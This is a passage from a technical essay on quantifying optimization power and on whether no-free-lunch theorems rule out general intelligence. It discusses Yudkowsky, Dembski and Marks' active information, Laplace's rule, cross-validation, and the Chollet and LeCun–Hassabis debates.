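The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also helps people achieve unlikely goals. Armstrong accepted that a foolish king outscores a brilliant peasant by this measure, and thought this proper for a measure of actual power. It would be wrong for a measure of intelligence, and Yudkowsky again answered that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". But money also works in many domains, so only efficiency can distinguish intelligence from wealth, and Yudkowsky never managed to quantify efficiency.

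Another problem is that a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. In Armstrong's example, eight outcomes have values from 0 to 7. The best scores 3 bits, and would even if its value rose to ten trillion. A coin flip between the best and the fourth best averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain. But if the best were worth ten trillion, nearly everyone would prefer the coin flip.

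*Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews some attempts to include these values. Adding a constant to all utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change what an agent would choose, so it shouldn't change the measure either. One proposal therefore counts utility from the worst possible outcome upwards, but its result changes if someone adds a dreadful outcome that has no chance of happening. Another, by John Wentworth, turns the utility function $U$ into a probability distribution:

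$$P_U(x) = \frac{2^{U(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{U(y)}}$$

Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code designed for $P_U$. One unit of utility corresponds to one bit, so doubling all utilities doubles the number of bits gained, even though the agent's choices stay the same. The post ends without a satisfactory measure. One commenter doubted that such a measure was needed, since utilities are necessary for choosing between gambles but not for describing how far a system has moved up a ranking.

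Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer. The last objection, from a commenter, is that this resembles a common misuse of p-values, because evidence depends on how probable the actual event is under each hypothesis. If any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, but it affects only the inference to an optimizer, and 10 bits still accurately describes how good the outcome was.

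Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, compare both hypotheses. Let $A$ be the set of outcomes at least as good as a given one, $P_0(A)$ the chance of reaching $A$ without any knowledge of the problem, and $P(A)$ the chance that the search in question reaches it. They use $\log\,[P(A)/P_0(A)]$, the log-likelihood ratio when one records only that the outcome fell in $A$. If the search is certain to succeed, $P(A) = 1$ and the formula reduces to Yudkowsky's. In the commenter's example, recording only "at least 10 bits" omits the decisive fact that the outcome fell short of 100 bits.

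### Active information and intelligent design

This ratio is called active information. William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, developed it with the engineer Robert Marks. Their paper *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009) uses the example of a lock with five digits. Eight different guesses have a chance of 8 in 100,000 of opening it, which is 13.6 bits of difficulty. Knowing that all the digits are even leaves only 3,125 combinations, which lowers the difficulty to 8.6 bits. The 5-bit difference is the active information. Yudkowsky's measure corresponds to the 13.6 bits, the difficulty of hitting the target by blind search. In his measure, the outcome achieved determines the target.

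The two approaches also agree about blind search. Dembski and Marks calculate that $Q$ random guesses supply about $\log_2 Q$ bits compared with a single guess, so 1,024 guesses supply only one bit more than 512. "Information" is a slightly misleading word here, because a searcher who knows nothing about the problem can gain bits just by guessing more often.

One of their examples shows how much an algorithm can gain from matching its problem. A program looks for a hidden string of 131 bits by flipping one random bit at a time and keeping the change if more bits are now correct. Starting with every bit wrong, it needs about 715 flips on average. Blind search would reach at most about 10 bits of optimization power in 715 evaluations, while this program reaches 131. It succeeds because the score counts correct bits, so every improvement brings it closer to the target.

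Dembski and Marks conclude that evolutionary algorithms should not be described as creating new information, because the information comes from the programmer. The paper is about computer searches, but Dembski (2009), in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, presented it as support for intelligent design. Its criticism is fair for a simulation whose author wrote the answer into the scoring rule. The paper's measure can't show whether the criticism also applies to nature, because the logarithm compares two chances of success and comes out the same whether the search suits the problem because of a programmer, a regularity of nature or luck.

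Yudkowsky and Dembski agree that success far beyond the baseline needs an explanation, but disagree about what can count as one. Yudkowsky treats natural selection as an optimizer in its own right, one that proceeds by small steps where a human engineer would make a large jump. It requires a world in which small genetic changes often have small effects, but it doesn't need to be given the answer.

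Advocates of design can reply that such worlds are rare. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves that among search problems with targets of a given size, at most a fraction $2^{-b}$ give a particular algorithm $b$ or more bits of active information. As an argument about nature, this has the weakness that Yudkowsky found in the no-free-lunch theorems, because it counts all problems equally, and the problems found in nature need not be a random sample of them.

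In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) ask where the help for a successful search comes from. Yudkowsky's reply does not answer this, since it takes the order of the universe as given. But measuring how surprising that order is would require a probability distribution over possible universes, which raises the problem of counting outcomes again. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer note that a uniform distribution isn't feasible when the range is unbounded, as it may be for a constant of nature. They use the distribution with the highest entropy that meets certain constraints, so the number of bits depends on the constraints chosen.

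## Do the theorems rule out general intelligence?

People have used results about search to argue against general intelligence as well as for intelligent design. In a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, attacked the idea that an AI able to design better AIs would soon far surpass human intelligence. He argued that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that the no-free-lunch theorem proves this, since no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. In his view, an octopus has an intelligence specialised in being an octopus, and a human has one specialised in being human.

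Yudkowsky answered that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), his fullest statement of the argument. He agreed that people would do badly in a universe where the future had no compact relation to the past. But people can function on the Moon, even though evolution never prepared them for it, because induction still works there. An electron, for example, has the same charge as on Earth. An octopus couldn't learn to function on the Moon, so some minds are more general than others in our universe, even if none is general across all universes.

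### A ladder of predictors

Yudkowsky made the comparison precise with coin flips. The least general predictor on his list always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and for no other. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias instead. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, it gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

Laplace's rule follows from assuming at the start that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A human is more general than Laplace's rule and can spot a repeating pattern such as HTTHTT, where the rule would only learn that a third of the flips are heads. Solomonoff induction, which predicts from the universal distribution, is the most general. It can learn any pattern that a short program generates, although no computer can run it exactly.

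Yudkowsky added that this generality is "not all that expensive", even in a maximum-entropy universe. He gave no figures, but they are easy to supply. Charge a predictor $-\log_2 p$ bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability $p$, so that a 50–50 guess always costs one bit. The total costs for 1,000 flips are:

| Flips | Always 50–50 | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
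| 500 heads | 1,000 | 1,171.5 | 1,004.7 |
| 730 heads | 1,000 | 841.5 | 846.3 |
| 70 heads | 1,000 | 1,788.5 | 371.6 |
| HTT repeated | 1,000 | 1,409.7 | 923.7 |

Laplace's rule gives any particular sequence of $n$ flips with $h$ heads a probability of $1/[(n+1)\binom{n}{h}]$, so compared with assuming a fair coin it costs an extra

$$\log_2\left[(n+1)\binom{n}{h}\right]-n$$

bits. With 500 heads in 1,000 flips this is 4.7 bits, and that is the worst case. With 730 heads it is about −154, a large saving. The worst case grows very slowly, to 9.6 bits after a million flips. Yudkowsky wrote that none of his predictors need do much worse than 50–50 in a maximum-entropy world, which is true of Laplace's rule but not of the fixed guess, which wastes 171.5 bits on 500 heads.

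These savings don't contradict the theorems. Laplace's rule beats the fair-coin assumption on only about 1% of all possible sequences, and averaged over all of them it uses 3.9 more bits. If predictions were scored only as right or wrong, the two would tie, because every rule would average 500 mistakes. Laplace's rule uses slightly more bits on almost every sequence, but it saves many bits on the few sequences that are typical of a biased coin.

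The same insurance is available to any predictor that averages over several hypotheses. Suppose it gives the fair-coin hypothesis a weight $w$. Its probability for a sequence $x$ of $n$ flips, written $\xi(x)$, is then at least $w$ times the fair coin's, so

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le n + \log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

A mixture that gives the fair coin a weight of 1/1,024 loses at most 10 bits relative to it, however long the sequence. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that the same kind of bound holds against every hypothesis in the mixture. Solomonoff induction has this guarantee against the fair coin because its mixture includes it, but human beings have no such guarantee.

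A learner can also start with strong assumptions that evidence can still change. Chollet had asked how a human brain would cope in the body of an octopus. Yudkowsky allowed that the motor cortex might be like the fixed 0.73 guess, unable to learn anything else, but said it might instead be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. Such a learner starts with a 73% estimate for heads, which falls to 13% after 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

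### Hedging costs more in search

Chollet's version of the theorem was about solving problems, but Yudkowsky answered it with an example about predicting coin flips. The change matters because a predictor sees each flip whatever it guessed, so it can test all its hypotheses on the same flips. If it starts by dividing its probability equally among N hypotheses, its total log loss is at most log N greater than that of the best hypothesis.

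A searcher learns only the score of the candidate it tests. If it gives one strategy a share $w$ of its evaluations, it may take up to $1/w$ times as long to find the maximum as that strategy would alone. A predictor that spreads its bets equally over 1,024 possibilities loses at most 10 bits, but a searcher that does the same can take 1,024 times as long. The needle functions come within a factor of two of this limit, since each needle has a strategy that finds it on the first test, while a searcher who doesn't know its position tests about half the candidates on average. Everitt and colleagues' linear bound on search time is a more general case of the same difficulty. Generality therefore adds little to a predictor's loss in bits, but Yudkowsky's example doesn't show how much it slows a search.

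### Do real learners suit real data?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, apply the universal distribution to classification. They leave out optimisation, which they consider more complex because a searcher's actions affect what it observes later. Their first result, which they call "extremely weak", is that some algorithm has an expected error below one half if there are enough cases and it sees the labels of all but a fixed number of them. The proof requires only a learner that expects an unbroken run of 1s to continue.

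They also analysed an algorithm that picks the simplest function consistent with its training data. If it trains on a small random fraction $\theta$ of $n$ cases, its error on the rest is at most roughly $2K/(n\theta)$, where $K$ is the complexity of the true function in bits. For a function of 1,000 bits, a million cases and a training fraction of a tenth, this bound is about 2%, ignoring some constants. The training cases have to be well spread. If the label of a four-bit string is its first bit, and the algorithm trains on only the eight strings beginning with 0, the simplest hypothesis is that every label is 0, which is wrong for all the other strings. The result supports the idea of a general-purpose learner, but this algorithm is incomputable, so it can't be implemented.

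Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for a similar preference in learners used in practice. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks did well even though the images had no spatial structure. A theoretical limit on their error, calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed, was close to their error in the tests.

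Goldblum and colleagues also measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which the formula $(2+i)\times i$ generates. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer, and larger versions of the model gave simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights gave repetitive sequences higher probability, and that bias can't have come from data.

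Ebtekar and colleagues review newer evidence, which they call preliminary. Researchers have trained networks to approximate Solomonoff induction using only the output of random programs, and a 2026 project evolved the program generator along with the network. Goldblum and colleagues warned in 2024 that transformers, the networks behind language models, do a bounded amount of computation per input and so can't run many simple algorithms. Ebtekar and colleagues say that models that write out their reasoning have since moved closer to universal computation. It remains unknown whether ordinary training favours short programs in general.

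### Cross-validation and its reverse

If no learner suits every problem, perhaps a general procedure can choose the right learner each time. Cross-validation is the usual one: hold back part of the data, train each candidate algorithm on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the part held back. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that it could choose among 100 million models with 20,000 held-back cases. With more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error on new cases would exceed its measured error by less than 3.4 percentage points. (The formula they cite gives 2.4.)

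Wolpert replies that without an assumption about the world, cross-validation is no better than its reverse. He compares two scientists with the same list of favourite algorithms. One uses cross-validation, choosing the algorithm that did best on held-back data, and the other uses "anti-cross-validation", choosing the one that did worst. Each scientist follows a fixed rule for turning data into predictions, so each counts as a learning algorithm and the theorem applies to both. They therefore perform equally well on unseen cases when averaged uniformly over all possible worlds.

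Wolpert's *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) gives an example with two algorithms. One always predicts the more common label in the sample, and the other always predicts the less common one. If every case in the world has the same label, choosing between them by cross-validation always gives the right prediction, and choosing by anti-cross-validation always gives the wrong one. The theorem then guarantees that anti-cross-validation beats a coin toss under some other distribution, and in this example cross-validation must do worse than a coin toss under that distribution.

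Such worlds aren't strange. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* describes an urn that starts with ten red and ten white balls. If someone draws three red balls and six white ones without putting them back, the colour drawn less often is more likely to come next. The probability of red is 7/11, while Laplace's rule gives 4/11.

Goldblum and colleagues' calculation and Wolpert's theorem are compatible. The calculation guarantees that misleading scores are rare, whatever the true function is, but it doesn't give the probability that a good score is misleading once someone has seen it. In a maximum-entropy world, a model would have less than a one in $2^{10{,}000}$ chance of getting 90% of 20,000 yes-or-no cases right, and even if it did, its next prediction would be no better than a coin toss. Such a score is overwhelming evidence against a maximum-entropy world,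 but no evidence against a world where the pattern holds for every case observed so far and then stops. The calculation excludes worlds of that second kind by assuming that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

Wolpert makes the same criticism of Lattimore and Hutter, who in his view simply assume a prior that favours short programs, which is consistent with the theorems. He also objects to the prior behind Laplace's rule, which treats all frequencies of heads as equally likely, though he was criticising the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, not Yudkowsky. He points out that statistical physics succeeds by treating all patterns as equally likely instead. That is a good reason not to take Laplace's prior for a law of nature, but it does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because the rule loses only those 3.9 bits per 1,000 flips when all patterns are equally likely.

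### Can experience justify the assumption?

The world's past order cannot ultimately justify the belief that it is orderly, although most people would give it as their reason. Wolpert illustrated the problem with Professors Smith and Jones. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that it remains even for a learner who has found out the complete function behind each problem in a series so far, because every possible function for the next problem is compatible with this experience, and each is compatible with equally many continuations of the series. They direct this point at Goldblum and colleagues, whose case for simplicity rests on its past success.

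Yudkowsky had admitted in the 2008 essay that the rules of probability alone don't solve the problem of induction. He imagined creatures who believe that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. They justify using a rule that never works by saying "it's never worked for us before," so their reasoning supports itself just as ours does.

Yudkowsky's answer was to keep questioning every principle, including induction, with the mind one already has, since no other is available. He expects the future to resemble the past because this rule has worked so far, because a simple universe would explain why it worked, and because evolution would have eliminated brains that used the opposite rule. He accepted that this reasoning is a loop. In *My Kind of Reflection*, on Read the Sequences, he concluded that it's okay to use induction to reason about whether induction will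 keep working. He distinguished this reasoning from a sheet of paper that declares everything written on it true, because there is a believable causal explanation of how an evolved brain comes to represent the world accurately, but none for the paper.

The appeal to evolution is weaker than it seems, because selection helps with the future only if the population favoured suitable patterns from the beginning. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to every possible input. Each day brings one input, and every creature that responds wrongly dies. If all sets of responses are equally common at the start, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real populations favoured suitable patterns from the start, because simple molecular machinery arises more often than complicated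 machinery.

They also try to argue without claiming that the world is simple. They give Solomonoff induction access to all the information its user has, such as a copy of the web. They prove that another predictor can beat it by more than a constant number of bits only if that predictor's code contains extra information about the data. Solomonoff induction may still predict badly, but no realistic alternative would do much better. The proof allows unlimited computing time, so it doesn't settle what a real machine should do.

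Yudkowsky and Wolpert are closer here than their reputations suggest. Yudkowsky doubts that any argument could persuade an "ideal philosopher of perfect emptiness", and Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation. They still differ over how much an undisputed assumption matters. Whatever the answer, the problem of induction is no special obstacle to machines, because people face it too.

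### The argument from human brains

The theorems cover any rule for turning observations into predictions or tests, whether neurons or chips carry it out, so if they ruled out general intelligence in machines, they would also rule it out in people. AISafety.info similarly argues that the theorems haven't stopped humans from exploiting the universe's structure, and won't stop artificial systems from doing so "much more effectively".

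The argument shows that the theorems can't keep machines below the human level. It doesn't refute Chollet, who denied only that human intelligence is general. Yudkowsky also needs separate support for the words "much more effectively", since brains are evidence only of what brains can do. For Go, he provides it by citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that far surpassed human players in 2017 after three days of playing against itself. But a Go program can practise on a perfect copy of its world, which few other learners can do.

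*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the theorems uninteresting because nobody needs an intelligence that does well in all environments instead of just most. But it asks whether a subtler obstacle makes intelligence hard to generalise. Proving that such an obstacle exists would take a different theorem, about the environments that minds actually encounter.

### What does "general" mean?

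The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly* reports a dispute from December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued on a podcast that human intelligence only seems general. He uses "general" to mean good at every kind of task, and he thinks humans fall far short of that. For example, he says people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play.

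Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agreed that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. He calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers brains and today's large AI models approximately general in this sense.

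Taken literally, this claim is too strong. For any program that predicts bits, another program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every bit of it wrong, however much time and data it has. Nobody needs to predict that sequence, so the counterexample may not matter to Hassabis's argument. A larger problem is that a system able to represent every function still needs a suitable inductive bias to learn the right one from limited data.

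LeCun and three co-authors developed his side in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They answer Hassabis that with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that definitions of artificial general intelligence based on human abilities are inconsistent, because human abilities aren't general. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that definitions requiring true generality are infeasible. One definition they criticize is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, which describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, meaning all computable ones.

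The theorem doesn't support that last step. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simpler environments more weight, so it lacks the equal weighting that produces a tie. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This separate argument works only if the tasks have nothing in common. Laplace's rule is one line of arithmetic, yet it works for every possible bias of a coin. Encoding 1,000 flips with it takes at most 10 bits more than encoding them with the best fixed bias known in advance.

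Goldfeder and colleagues make the more modest claim that a specialist can beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. This is true, as the fixed 0.73 guess beats Laplace's rule by 4.8 bits on the coin it was chosen for. The size of the gap in real systems is an empirical question. They point to AlphaFold, which was built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, and to cases where training a network on one task harms its performance on another.

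Instead of general intelligence, they propose aiming for a system that can quickly learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They refuse to call this system general. But the standard Yudkowsky used against Chollet was doing well in a broad range of the environments our universe produces. By that standard, the system would be more general than any human.
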